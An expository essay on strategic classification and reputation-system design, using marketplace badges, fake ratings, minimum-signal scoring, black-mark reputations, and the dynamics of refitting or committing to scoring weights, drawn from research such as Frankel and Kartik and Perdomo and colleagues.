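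Suppose a marketplace wants to give a badge to reliable sellers, defined as those with at least 50 genuine good ratings. The badge is worth $200 to any seller, and a fake rating costs $10. A seller will buy up to 19 fakes, because 20 would cost as much as the badge is worth. If the threshold is 50 ratings, every seller with at least 31 genuine ones gets the badge. If the threshold is 69, a seller with 50 genuine ratings buys 19 fakes and qualifies, while one with 49 would need 20 and gives up. The badge then goes to all the reliable sellers and no others, but those with fewer than 69 genuine ratings have to buy fakes to get it. The table assumes 100 sellers, one with each number of genuine ratings from 0 to 99.

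| Ratings needed | Unreliable sellers who get the badge | Average cost to a reliable seller |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 19 | $0 |
| 60 | 9 | $11 |
| 69 | 0 | $38 |

*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) calls the average cost to deserving people the social burden. It proves that, for a broad class of costs, raising the threshold to gain accuracy always increases this burden. The threshold of 69 is the Stackelberg equilibrium, with the highest accuracy and the highest burden of the three. A threshold above 69 would shut out some reliable sellers and raise the cost to the rest. The best choice between 50 and 69 depends on how much harm an unreliable seller with a badge can do.

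The burden is also heavier for some sellers than for others. Sellers who must pay $20 for a fake rating will buy at most nine, so at a threshold of 69 they need 60 genuine ratings, while others need 50. Milli and colleagues show, using American credit scores as an illustration, that the gap between an advantaged and a disadvantaged group can widen as the operator becomes more accurate. The calculation also assumes that every seller will cheat if cheating is profitable. A reliable seller with 60 genuine ratings who refuses to buy fakes gets no badge at a threshold of 69, so raising the threshold partly selects for sellers who are willing to cheat.

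To combine several signals, the operator needs to know what it costs to fake each combination. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient method for costs like those of the books, where each profile has a price and a person pays only the difference when moving to a more expensive one. The best rule is then to accept any profile whose price meets a threshold. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) objects that such costs are unrealistic, because they always make moving between any two profiles free in at least one direction. For example, a seller with many ratings and slow deliveries could switch to few ratings and fast deliveries for free, or the other way round. For general costs, Hardt and colleagues proved that even approximating the best rule can be computationally intractable.

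Rough estimates of what agents lose by gaming a signal can still help. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using their own guess at what spammers lose by changing a message. The method classified more accurately than a standard one, even with only a little gaming and substantial errors in the estimates. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) drops the assumption that the operator knows what agents lose. Instead, the operator learns from how agents respond to successive rules.

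Fakes may also hurt other sellers, for instance if only the ten highest-rated get a badge. *Strategic Classification with Externalities* (Hossain, Micha and colleagues, 2024) studies such contests. Under certain assumptions, a contest has only one equilibrium in which no agent randomizes, and the operator can calculate it and choose its rule accordingly.

### When real effort pays better than faking

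In the badge example, sellers can change a rating count only by faking it. Real sellers can also improve in response to a score. A signal that nobody could influence would end gaming but would also give sellers no reason to do better.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, worked out when a score can encourage real effort. One of their examples is a site that ranks restaurants by their reviews and by how many customers check in. The owner can pay for fake reviews, pay people to check in, or improve the food, which raises both signals. Suppose, using the numbers from their classroom example, that an hour spent on the food adds 2 points to each signal, while an hour spent faking either signal adds 3 points to that signal only.

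Faking is the quicker way to raise either signal, yet the site can still make cooking the best use of the owner's time. If a share w of the score comes from reviews and the rest from visits, an hour adds:

- 2 points if he spends it on the food;
- 3w points if he spends it on fake reviews;
- 3(1 − w) points if he spends it on fake visits.

Cooking pays best whenever w is between one third and two thirds. If the site counted only reviews, he would buy reviews.

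If an hour of faking added 5 points instead of 3, cooking could be the owner's best use of time only if w were both at most 0.4 and at least 0.6, which is impossible. A more complicated formula wouldn't help, because the owner can fake 2 points of reviews in 24 minutes and 2 points of visits in another 24. That gives him everything an hour of cooking would have added, with 12 minutes left for more faking.

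The general test is to find the quickest mix of other activities that raises every signal at least as much as an hour of the desired work does. If that mix takes less than an hour, agents will never do the desired work under any score that rises with its signals. If it takes an hour or more, Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that some weighted sum of the signals will make the desired work a best response. So if no weighted sum works, a more complex formula won't help. The operator needs another signal that good work raises, or a way to make faking slower.

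The test doesn't depend on how many hours an agent has or how quickly returns diminish, although the right weights do. It requires the operator to know what an hour of each activity achieves, and it assumes that agents always want a higher score. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) instead considers pass-or-fail rules, under which agents put in just enough effort to be reasonably sure of passing. So a seller who already qualifies comfortably for a badge has no reason to improve.

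A signal can also discourage useful behavior. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite Virginia Eubanks's concern about a child-welfare tool that counts a family's use of public services. Families might avoid food stamps or public housing for fear that the tool would label them high-risk.

### Scoring by the lowest signal

Faking one signal may lower another, a possibility that Kleinberg and Raghavan's model leaves out. For example, a researcher who floods a journal archive with machine-written papers may pick up a few more citations, but the share of his papers that anybody cites will fall. Prost builds his theory on such side effects. He describes gaming with a matrix that has a row for each action and a column for each signal. Each entry is how much one unit of the action raises or lowers that signal. He also gives each action a cost, in the same units as the score.

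Take two signals and one gaming action that adds 4 to the first signal, takes 1 from the second and costs 0.5:

| Honest profile | Profile after gaming | Change in the average | Change in the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | (9, 4) | +1.5 | −1 |
| (2, 5) | (6, 4) | +1.5 | +2 |

If the score is the average, an agent with either profile benefits from gaming, since the gain of 1.5 exceeds the cost of 0.5. If the score is the minimum, an agent at (5, 5) loses by gaming, but an agent at (2, 5) still gains because its score depends on the signal it can fake.

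Prost proved a limit on this gain, assuming that the costs and effects of gaming are proportional to how much an agent games. If no mix of gaming actions raises every signal by more than the mix costs, an agent scored by his lowest signal can gain, after costs, at most the gap between his highest and lowest honest signals. The limit is 0 for an agent with honest signals of (5, 5) and 3 for one with (2, 5).

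The proof uses a weighted average of the signals that no gaming action can raise by more than the action's cost. Here, weights of 30% on the first signal and 70% on the second work, because each unit of the action adds 4 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.7 = 0.5 to the average, which is exactly its cost. Gaming therefore can't raise the agent's weighted average minus his costs above its honest level. His minimum signal never exceeds his weighted average, so his minimum minus his costs can't exceed that level either. The honest average, in turn, can't exceed his highest honest signal. When his honest signals are (2, 5), their weighted average is 4.1. He can reach this limit by taking 0.6 units of the action, which gives him signals of 4.4 and 4.4 at a cost of 0.3. His net gain over his honest minimum of 2 is 2.1.

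An operator who knew the matrix could use the 30/70 average as the score, and then neither agent would gain by gaming. The minimum gives a weaker guarantee, but the operator doesn't need to know the matrix to use it. This is the minimum's main advantage, because attackers keep inventing new actions.

But taking the minimum doesn't prevent gaming if the signals are poorly chosen. Suppose the agent discovers a second trick that adds 4 to the second signal, takes 1 from the first and also costs 0.5. Using both tricks raises each signal by 3 for a total cost of 1, and he can repeat them for as long as the effects hold. To prevent this, the operator would have to raise the cost of each trick to 1.5 or add a signal that one of them lowers.

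The minimum also makes gaming harder to learn. An agent at (5, 5) who learns to fake one signal gets no higher score, so he can't tell by trial and error that he has made progress. Under an average, faking either signal would raise his score. Prost compares the minimum to HIV treatment, in which a virus that resists one drug is still suppressed by the others. The comparison is weaker for an agent who can read the rules and plan to fake the signals together.

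When combining signals, it matters which resource an attacker has to fake to raise each one. On X, people judge a reply by its "ratio", meaning whether it got more likes than the post it answers. One farm of fake accounts can raise both the ratio and the number of likes, so the two aren't independent signals. Prost recommends drawing signals from different resources, such as identities, human time, reputation at stake, long-term consistency and support from separate communities. Reading time, for example, is a signal based on human time. People read English non-fiction at about 238 words a minute, so a review of a 7,000-word paper that arrives five minutes after the reviewer opened it can't come from a full reading.

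### What the minimum costs honest agents

Prost applied this theory to his scientific publishing system, MagMell. It is still only a specification, so all his results come from synthetic data.

His first attempt, which turned every signal into a percentile and took the minimum, went badly. Many of the signals, such as reading time or how often authors return each other's citations, only help to detect cheats. Honest researchers differ on them by chance, so the minimum ranked people largely by their worst luck. A newcomer who had done nothing ranked at the 89th percentile, above an established strong researcher at the 75th.

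The revised design ranks authors on recognition, which comes mainly from citations, and uses the other signals as screens. A screen lowers an author's score only if the author is in roughly the worst 2% on that signal. Under this design, the strong researcher ranked at the 89th percentile and the idle newcomer at the 27th.

Prost compared the minimum with three other ways to combine the signals. One was the geometric mean, which multiplies the signals together and takes the root. The table shows how many percentage points a newcomer with one strong paper gained or lost in rank by cheating, before counting the cost of the attack:

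| Attack | Minimum | Average | Geometric mean | Recognition only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 machine-written papers | +3.1 | −10.4 | −21.9 | +3.0 |
| 50 machine-written papers | −61.4 | −2.3 | −33.1 | +18.2 |
| 400 citations from false identities | −61.8 | +42.0 | −16.0 | +39.0 |
| 400 citations from a colluding group | −61.8 | −10.7 | −42.9 | +39.4 |

Under the minimum, large attacks backfired because they triggered a screen. Adding a small number of papers still helped attackers slightly, because the screen has to let through honest authors who have a few uncited papers.

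But the minimum ranked honest accounts less accurately. The correlation between their scores and their true quality was 0.51 under the minimum, 0.57 under the geometric mean and 0.62 under the average. When recognition was a poor guide to quality, the correlation was only 0.31 under the minimum and 0.49 under the average. The minimum discards what the other signals show about quality, and this information is most useful when the main signal is weak.

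Screens also flagged honest people. About 5% of honest accounts lost at least 10 points of rank and went to a human examiner. When the population included honest researchers with unusual habits, such as reading fast, they went to an examiner 9.5% of the time, compared with 3.5% for the rest.

These results don't show that the minimum is the best choice, because the geometric mean ranked honest accounts better and also made every attack in the comparison lose rank. Its weakness is that strong signals can make up for weak ones. For the newcomer, the penalty for using false identities shrank from 26 points to 16 as the number of false citations grew from 20 to 400. Prost's attackers followed fixed plans, and he hasn't yet tested either rule against attackers who search for the best mix of actions.

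Another simulation showed how a ranking can distort the signals it relies on. Endorsing a paper made it more visible, so more people read and cited it, whatever its quality. When Prost judged endorsers by later citations, those who endorsed at random gained slightly and honest endorsers gained nothing. When he instead counted only citations beyond the number expected from the paper's readership, honest endorsers gained an average of 1.3% of the reputation they had staked and random ones lost 1.3%. Raw counts of sales or good ratings have the same problem on any site that shows popular sellers first.

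The same simulation showed a weakness in percentile screens. A coalition with 5% of the authors was too large for a screen that catches the worst 2%, and its members ranked 34 points higher than their quality warranted. Adding a fixed limit on returned citations made them rank 27 points lower than their quality warranted.

### Counting only bad marks

Some scores count only failures. The Better Business Bureau, for example, has told consumers how many complaints a firm has received but not how many customers it served. False praise can't improve such a score, but a rival can damage it with false complaints. Because a new account starts with the best possible score, the system needs the entry costs or deposits that stop sellers from resetting their identities.

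Aperjis, Miao and Zeckhauser (2010), in *Variable Temptations and Black Mark Reputations*, found that sellers with more bad marks can be less likely to cheat. In their model, all sellers have the same character, but the temptation to cheat varies from one sale to the next. Buyers see only a seller's number of bad marks and permanently stop trusting the seller once that number reaches a limit. The result holds in every equilibrium where buyers either fully trust or fully distrust sellers with a given number of marks.

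Suppose an honest sale earns the seller 1, and cheating earns an extra amount that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 20. The seller has a 90% chance of surviving to the next sale, and two marks for cheating end her career. With one mark, cheating again would end her career, so she does it only when the extra gain exceeds 14.9, which is 26% of the time. With a clean record, she can cheat once without ending her career, so she does it whenever the extra gain exceeds 11.3, which is 44% of the time.

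A more lenient limit can destroy trust. With three marks allowed instead of two, a seller with a clean record would cheat 54% of the time. If a buyer gains 1 from an honest sale and loses 1 when the seller cheats, he won't buy from her.

The prediction reverses if some sellers are less honest than others, because a bad mark then suggests a dishonest seller. Prost cites evidence from eBay that fits this better. After a seller's first bad rating, sales drop sharply and further bad ratings arrive markedly faster. But the later ratings may also come faster because buyers complain more readily once somebody else has, or because a seller with fewer sales has less business to protect. The operator can find out more by inspecting purchases from sellers with no bad marks and from sellers with one.

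When Aperjis and colleagues also let buyers see the number of sales, sellers' long-run behaviour in their model did not change. But the number matters a great deal for sorting sellers, because three complaints in 30 sales is a much worse record than three in 30,000. A permanent tally of complaints is also hard on busy honest sellers. If 2% of honest sales produce a mistaken complaint, a seller who never cheats will accumulate two complaints per 100 sales on average.

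Bad marks are also harder to check than good ones. When Prost tried to confirm honest criticisms using what independent readers later did, 98% remained unsettled because few people read the poor papers being criticized. A marketplace that relies on complaints may have to pay for its own test purchases to check them.

### Whether to publish the rule

Operators often keep their scoring rules secret to make them harder to game. Hardt and colleagues doubt that this works for long, because information leaks and outsiders can learn a rule from its results. For example, a cheat with disposable accounts can find a secret threshold between 1 and 100 in seven tries by halving the range each time. An honest seller with one account can't experiment like this. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that secrecy favours insiders who know how the system works.

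Secrecy can even cause gaming. In the restaurant example where faking adds 3 points, an owner who knows that reviews and visits count equally will improve his food, but one who wrongly believes that only reviews count will buy reviews.

The case for secrecy is strongest where faking is easy and no available signal rewards good work more. Hardt and colleagues accept that some rules may work well only when kept secret. Secrecy can also give the operator time to look for a better signal. But an operator that relies on secrecy should know how the score would perform if the rule leaked. Prost assumes throughout that the attacker knows the rules.

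A site can publish its rule, including which signals count and how much, and still choose at random whose orders to inspect. A seller then can't use past inspections to predict whether he will be next.

### Questions to ask of each signal

Suppose a lodging site is thinking of scoring hosts by how quickly they answer messages. Before it adds this signal, it should ask:

1. What would a good host do to raise it? He would answer guests sooner, which they want. If he could do nothing, the signal might still help guests choose, but it wouldn't encourage better service.
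2. What is the cheapest way to fake it? An automatic reply costs almost nothing. A member of staff should try this on a test account and note the cost and the effect on the host's rank.
3. What else does the trick change? An automatic reply rarely answers the question, so guests have to write again. If the site also counts how many messages a guest sends before getting an answer, the trick will damage that signal.
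4. Can the same resource fake another signal? A chatbot that gives plausible answers might improve both the reply time and the message count. The site would then need something a chatbot can't supply, such as guests' reports after their stay.
5. Which honest hosts will do badly? Those with day jobs will answer late. If the score is the minimum, this one figure could decide their rank, so the site might penalize only extremely slow replies.
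6. Can a host avoid having a figure at all? He might ask guests to telephone. If the site leaves out missing figures, slow hosts will do this.
7. Does the score itself change the signal? Hosts near the top of the list get more messages and may answer more slowly as a result. The site should compare hosts who receive similar numbers of messages.
8. Would the signal still be useful if every host knew exactly how the site calculated it? If not, the site should decide in advance what will replace it.

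## Decide how often to change the scoring rule

When sellers learn to game a scoring rule, operators usually refit it, meaning they re-estimate it from recent data. But sellers have already altered those data by responding to the old rule, and they will respond to the new one too. An operator that refits every month may arrive at a stable rule, or it may keep swinging between trusting a signal too much and too little. Even a stable rule may be less accurate than one the operator could have chosen and kept.

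### What refitting does to a single weight

*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) studies a designer who estimates each agent's quality from a signal that the agent can inflate. One of its examples is a sales platform where some sellers buy fake reviews. Sellers differ in quality and in gaming ability, which covers how easily they can fake reviews and how willing they are to do it.

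Suppose quality q and gaming ability g are independent, with variances of 1 and k, and measure each from its average. The site multiplies a seller's rating by a weight b to estimate his quality. The larger the weight, the more he gains by inflating his rating, so he shows a rating of

x = q + bg.

The extra amount is proportional to b if the cost of faking grows with the square of the amount faked. The site then inspects a sample of sellers to learn their true quality and refits. The weight that best fits data collected under b is

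b′ = 1/(1 + kb²).

After sellers have adapted to a weight b, the average squared error of the site's estimates is

(1 − b)² + kb⁴.

The first term comes from real differences in quality that the score understates, and the second from gaming that gets into the score. If all sellers had the same gaming ability, k would be 0. The site could then subtract the same amount from every rating and lose nothing, so the damage comes from differences in how much sellers game.

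A site that ignores ratings has b = 0 and an error of 1. When k = 1, a weight of b = 1 fits the initial data perfectly, because nobody inflates ratings before they count. Once the site uses that weight, sellers respond and the error rises to 1, no better than ignoring ratings. Successive refits change the weight to 0.50, 0.80, 0.61, 0.73 and 0.65, and it settles at 0.68, where the error is 0.32.

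Frankel and Kartik call a weight of 0.68 a fixed point because the data sellers produce under it lead the site to choose it again. This fixed point is also a Nash equilibrium. In the Stackelberg equilibrium, the site commits to a weight of 0.59, never refits, and has an error of only 0.29.

The weights of 0.68 and 0.59 come from Frankel and Kartik's numerical example. The path of successive refits and the results for larger k below are a worked illustration of their model, not a published finding.

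### Why the best weight looks wrong afterwards

At a weight of 0.68, the site makes the best possible use of its data, and the whole error of 0.32 comes from gaming that hides sellers' true quality. Lowering the weight to 0.59 discourages gaming and cuts this part of the error to 0.26, but adds 0.03 because the site now gives ratings less weight than is warranted. Lowering the weight a little always reduces the total error, because a small move away from the best-fitting weight adds almost no error but already reduces gaming.

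Frankel and Kartik proved that the best weight is below every positive fixed point. If quality and gaming ability are unrelated, the best weight is between 79% and 100% of the fixed point, so an operator that knows where refitting would settle should cut that weight by at most about a fifth.

Keeping to the lower weight is difficult because an analyst who refits the rule while 0.59 is in use will find that 0.74 fits better. On the existing data, switching to 0.74 would reduce the error from 0.29 to 0.26. But if the site makes the switch, sellers game the score more and the error rises to 0.37.

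Whether the operator should use a lower weight depends on what it wants. If raising the signal takes work that buyers value, a higher weight may be worth some loss of accuracy. If the operator also cares about the money sellers waste on faking, it should lower the weight further. Sometimes gaming ability is useful to know about. For example, a college may want students who are good at preparing for tests. Frankel and Kartik found that if the college values this skill enough, it should put more weight on test scores than refitting would.

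It also matters whether better or worse sellers game more. Frankel and Kartik think it plausible that unscrupulous sellers both buy more reviews and cut corners on their products. Gaming then narrows the gap in ratings between good and bad sellers. In extreme cases, refitting can be barely better than ignoring ratings, while the best fixed weight is nearly perfect. That weight can even exceed 1, because the site has to magnify the differences that gaming has shrunk.

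### When refitting never settles

With k = 10, sellers differ much more in how readily they game. Starting from a weight of 1, repeated refitting gives weights of 0.09, 0.92, and 0.10, and eventually alternates between about 0.89 and 0.11. When the weight is high, sellers inflate their ratings so much that the data look nearly worthless, and the site cuts the weight. Sellers then have little reason to game, so ratings become informative again and the site raises the weight.

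The errors in the two periods are about 6.2 and 0.8, an average of 3.5. The site would do better to ignore ratings. Yet when it raises the weight to 0.89, the change looks excellent because the error is only 0.11 on the data used to choose that weight.

Close to the fixed point, each refit multiplies the remaining gap by −2(1 − b), where b is the weight at the fixed point. The multiplier is negative, so the weight overshoots every time. The gap shrinks only if b is above one half, which happens when k is below 4. At k = 1, each refit removes about a third of the gap. Above k = 4, the weight ends up alternating between two values that add up to 1 and multiply to 1/k.

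The site can stop the swings by changing the weight more cautiously. If it moves only halfway from the current weight to the refitted one, then at k = 10 the weight goes from 1 to 0.55, 0.40 and 0.39, where it stays. Pooling the data from all past periods has a similar effect, because one period of heavy gaming then changes the estimate less. With pooling, the weight drops to 0.09 after the first refit and then rises slowly, reaching 0.30 by the fifth.

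| Policy | Weight at k = 1 | Error at k = 1 | Weight at k = 10 | Error at k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore ratings | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Keep the weight that fitted ungamed data | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Refit fully each period | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.89 and 0.11 | 3.5 on average |
| Move halfway each period | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Commit to the best weight | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

Cautious refitting still leads to the fixed point, which is less accurate than the best commitment. The site can close this gap by penalizing large weights, for example by choosing b to minimize the squared error plus λb². Refitting then gives a new weight of 1/(1 + λ + kb²), and when k = 10, setting λ to 1.05 makes the weight settle at its best value, 0.32. To choose λ, though, the site has to know how strongly sellers respond.

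Refitting can fail just as badly with several signals. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) simulated a rule with three weights that the operator re-estimated using only the latest period's data. The original rule had a squared loss of 0.27 without manipulation and 3,961 with it. Once agents had responded to each of the next three refits, the losses were about 626, 4,332 and 619. The weight on the first signal jumped between about 3 and nearly 0. After 1,000 refits the rule still hadn't settled, and its loss was 11,612.

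### A general condition for refitting to settle

Scores can change the behaviour they predict in ways other than gaming. For example, a bank that charges a risky borrower more makes him more likely to default. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave a condition under which repeated refitting converges in all such cases, including those where agents game the rule. It uses three numbers:

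- ε, the sensitivity, is the most that the data can shift when the rule changes by one unit. They measure the shift by the smallest average distance that the data points would have to move to turn one set of data into the other.
- β limits how abruptly the slope of the loss can change as the rule or the data change.
- γ measures how strongly the loss curves upwards around the best-fitting rule. A small γ means that many different rules fit almost equally well.

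If the operator refits from two different starting rules, the distance between the new rules is at most εβ/γ times the distance between the old ones. This is because changing the rule shifts the data by a limited amount, and that shift moves the best fit by a limited amount. If ε < γ/β, that factor is below 1, so each refit brings the rule closer to a single rule that further refitting leaves unchanged.

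How fast the rule approaches its resting point depends on εβ/γ. At 0.5, seven refits are enough to shrink any initial gap to less than 1% of its size. At 0.9, it may take 44, or almost four years of monthly refits. With a finite sample, Perdomo and colleagues could guarantee only that the rule gets close to the resting point, and only if ε is below half the usual limit.

Perdomo and colleagues also showed that refitting can fail to converge if any one of the three conditions on ε, β and γ is missing. Their simplest example has no limit on sensitivity. Applied to sellers, it has everyone work hard if the site predicts that less than half of deliveries will arrive on time, and slack off otherwise. If the site predicts 0, every parcel arrives on time, so it refits to 1. Every parcel then arrives late, and it refits to 0. Its squared error is 1 every time, whereas always predicting one half would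 give an error of one quarter. Human sellers would rarely all switch at the same point, but software agents running the same model might.

A simulation tested the condition on more realistic data, with a lender scoring 18,357 people from a public credit dataset. Applicants could change three of their ten features, such as the number of open credit lines, and changed them in proportion to the lender's weights. Refitting settled within a few rounds when features were hard to change and oscillated when they were easy to change. A gentler method, which nudged the weights after each round instead of re-estimating them fully, also settled when applicants responded weakly, even though its own theoretical condition never held. A failed condition therefore doesn't mean that refitting is bound to cycle.

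Most research on convergence since then has assumed a similar limit on sensitivity, according to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026). Stability is harder to achieve with several operators. In *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, Piliouras and Yu (2022) proved that decision-makers who all try to predict the same outcome can produce instability and even mathematical chaos if they update too aggressively. Marketplaces that share sellers could disturb one another's scores in this way.

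A stable rule also isn't necessarily the most accurate one. Perdomo and colleagues proved that the distance between the two is at most proportional to ε, so it is small when agents respond little. The most accurate rule can lie on either side of the stable one. Suppose new sellers with a good early signal satisfy 70% of buyers when their predicted satisfaction is 50%, while the rest satisfy 30% at the same prediction. Suppose also that a higher score brings more orders and so more practice. If each extra percentage point of predicted satisfaction raises actual satisfaction by a fifth of a point, refitting settles at predictions of 75% and 25%, both correct.

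By their formula, though, the site would have a lower squared error if it predicted 83% and 17%, because the exaggerated scores would push actual satisfaction to 77% and 23% and make outcomes more certain. Since the site would gain this accuracy partly by making weak sellers worse, an operator that cares about service should not judge its rule by accuracy alone.

### Slow operators lead and fast operators follow

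In all these models, agents finish adapting before the operator changes the rule again. But a large site may update its score daily while sellers change their habits once a month. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) shows that whichever side moves more slowly becomes the leader. The faster side has time to find its best response to each move, so the slower side does best by anticipating that response.

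Möhlmann and Zalmanson observed Uber drivers who sometimes agreed to log off together. The pricing system registered a shortage and raised fares, and the drivers then logged back on. The system responded so quickly that the drivers could plan around it.

In this model, the operator chooses a rule and the agents jointly choose how to alter their data. Each side tries to minimize its own loss. In each epoch, the slower side moves once, and then the faster side makes many updates. The agents are no-regret learners, meaning that their average loss approaches that of the best single action in hindsight.

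If the operator is slower than the agents, it can find its best commitment without knowing their costs. It makes a small random change to the rule, waits for the agents to adapt, measures its loss, and uses the result to choose the next change. Zrnic and colleagues proved that the operator's average shortfall from that commitment over T epochs is at most proportional to √d/T^(1/4), where d is the number of weights. Halving this bound takes 16 times as many epochs. A site that changes its rule once a month could therefore need many years to get close to its best commitment, although it may do better than the worst case.

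This result requires that the operator's loss after agents respond has only one local minimum, so that small improvements lead towards the best rule. It also requires epochs long enough for the agents to adapt almost completely. A fixed epoch length can be enough if the agents improve steadily in small steps and resume where the previous epoch ended.

If the operator updates the scoring rule faster than the agents adapt, it only has to find the rule that best fits their current behaviour before they adapt again. The more time it has, the closer average losses get to those of an equilibrium in which the agents lead.

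### When both sides prefer that agents lead

An operator might not always want to lead. Suppose sellers can inflate a rating by up to 2, in units where quality has a variance of 1. If the site leads, any positive weight makes all of them inflate by the full 2. The site's best choice is a weight of 0.2, which leaves a squared error of 0.8. At that weight, inflation raises each seller's score by only 0.4.

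If the sellers lead as a group, they know that the more they inflate, the less weight the site will give ratings. If they inflate by m, the site chooses a weight of 1/(1 + m²), so their scores rise by m/(1 + m²), which is highest at m = 1. They therefore inflate by only 1, the site chooses a weight of 0.5, its error falls to 0.5, and their scores rise by 0.5. Both sides do better, and the sellers inflate less. If the sellers could never inflate by more than 1, the outcome would be the same whichever side led.

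These figures follow from the formulas Zrnic and colleagues derived for linear regression. The example relies on the site's formula having no constant term. With one, the site could subtract a fixed amount from every rating, which would remove inflation that was the same for everyone.

Their other example, logistic regression, avoids this weakness because only agents who deserve a negative classification alter their data. They proved that neither side is worse off when the agents lead, whatever the original data look like. In simulations with one signal, the average good agent scored 2 and the average bad agent −2, with a standard deviation of 1. Bad agents could raise their scores by up to 1 or up to 2, depending on the simulation.

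When bad agents could add 2 and made up half or 90% of the population, both sides did clearly better in the long run if the agents led. When bad agents could add only 1, or made up only 10%, the two equilibria coincided. Results were similar when altering data had a cost instead of a limit, and the difference shrank as the cost rose. The order of play therefore matters most when gaming is easy and bad agents are common.

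Fast updating encourages restraint only if sellers can coordinate or if one of them is large enough to affect the rule. The agents in the theorem's model choose their action together, but a single seller among thousands barely affects the site's weight. In the rating example, he gains by inflating by 2 whatever the others do. If they all reason like this, the site ends up with a weight of 0.2 and an error of 0.8, however quickly it refits.

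This explains much of the apparent conflict with Frankel and Kartik, who recommend commitment. They compare commitment with the fixed point that a refitting site reaches when individual sellers take the weight as given. Zrnic and colleagues compare it with a different outcome, in which sellers anticipate the site's reaction and collectively choose their behaviour accordingly.

They also assume that agents update at a fixed speed, and that the operator can measure this speed and then choose to update faster or much more slowly. If agents could choose their speed too, and both sides wanted to lead, each might wait for the other and neither would move. Their theorems barely cover the case where operators and agents update at similar speeds.

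Later work has tried other assumptions about how agents and operators learn. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025) also varied the relative speed of the two sides, but with a population of institutions instead of one. Its findings on speed differ from those of Zrnic and colleagues, and it suggests that the number of institutions may be why. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) considers agents who learn from experience and don't always respond perfectly. In some cases, the operator can make an unlimited number of mistakes even though a perfect rule exists. Neither paper shows what speed an operator should choose, but both suggest testing fast updating before relying on its advantages.

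### Sellers who exploit a learning operator

An agent that understands how the operator learns can adapt to the current rule, and it can also lead the operator to learn a rule that the agent will later exploit. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, worked out how much such an agent can gain. In a reputation system, the operator is the no-regret learner, and a single large seller is the agent that plans ahead.

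Under mild assumptions, the seller can earn on average almost as much as if he could commit to a strategy and the operator gave its best response. He may earn more if the operator is mean-based, meaning it nearly always uses the rule that would have performed best over the whole past. Several standard learning algorithms are mean-based.

Deng and colleagues proved this with an artificial game. The table adapts it to an operator with three rules, X, Y and Z, and a seller with two behaviors, A and B. Each cell lists the seller's payoff first and the operator's second.

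| Operator's rule | Seller does A | Seller does B |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0, 0.01 | 0, −1 |
| Y | −2, −1 | −2, 1 |
| Z | −2, 0 | 2, 0 |

The seller wants to do B while the operator is using Z. If he commits to doing B more than half the time, the operator's best response is Y, and the seller loses 2. If he does B half the time or less, he can't average more than 0 under any rule. So he can earn at most 0 by committing to a fixed mix.

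Instead, the seller does A for 500 periods. X has the best record, so the operator uses it and the seller earns about 0. By the end, X would have earned the operator a total of 5, Y would have lost it 500, and Z would have earned nothing. The seller then does B for 500 periods. X's total drops below Z's after about five of them. Y is now the best reply, but it gains only 1 a period and starts 500 behind Z. The operator therefore uses Z for about 495 periods, and the seller earns 2 in each, an average of nearly 1 over the whole game.

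The operator has no regret in the technical sense, since no single rule would have done appreciably better over all 1,000 periods. But if it had used Y in the 495 periods when it used Z, it would have earned 1 in each of them. A no-swap-regret algorithm prevents this by making sure that, for each rule, no alternative would have done much better in just the periods when the operator used that rule. Deng and colleagues proved that against an operator using such an algorithm, the seller can't average appreciably more than he could by committing.

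Ordinary no-regret learning gives the same protection if the operator has only two rules to choose from, or if one side's gain is always the other's loss. Blum and Mansour had already shown how to turn any no-regret algorithm into a no-swap-regret one, so the defence doesn't require a completely new system.

The trick exposes a drawback of pooling old data. Pooling stopped the swings in the rating example, but a mean-based operator goes wrong because it counts old data as much as recent data. An operator can pool data to keep its weights stable and still check recent periods separately for signs that a seller has switched.

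Deng and colleagues left open how to calculate the seller's best plan in general. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025) and *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) study how hard that calculation is. Even if the best plan is too hard to calculate, an operator shouldn't rely on this for safety, because a simple plan, like the seller's single switch in the example, may be profitable enough.

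### Choosing between commitment, slow updates and fast updates

The operator first needs to know how strongly sellers respond to a signal. It could vary the signal's weight in one product category and watch the spread of ratings. In the model, the variance of ratings is 1 + kb², where b is the weight and k measures how strongly sellers respond. If the variance is 1 when ratings carry no weight and 1.9 once sellers have adapted to a weight of 0.3, then k is 0.9/0.09, or 10. With k that high, full refitting would make the weight cycle. This estimate assumes that nothing else changed the spread, so the operator should leave the weight alone in a similar category for comparison.

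The site should **commit** to a fixed weight when it has a reasonable estimate of how sellers respond to the weight and they are gaming mainly to influence its score. It should set the weight somewhat below the level where repeated refitting would settle, by up to a fifth in the simple model, and reduce it most for the signals that are easiest to fake. It should also decide in advance when to review the weight and what evidence would justify a change. Otherwise, the next analyst to refit the data will recommend raising it.

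Commitment works less well when many sites use the same signal. Frankel and Kartik give the example of banks that all rely on credit scores. A bank that gives the scores too little weight makes worse lending decisions than its rivals, and borrowers keep gaming their scores because the other banks still rely on them. The banks could reduce gaming only by acting together or under regulation.

A site should change its scoring rule slowly when it doesn't know how sellers will respond. It should make a small change, wait until the signal stops moving, and then inspect a new sample of sellers. Results from before sellers have adapted will make higher weights look better than they are. If sellers take six weeks to adapt, the site can try about eight changes a year. It can learn faster by trying different weights in separate regions, as long as sellers can't move between them.

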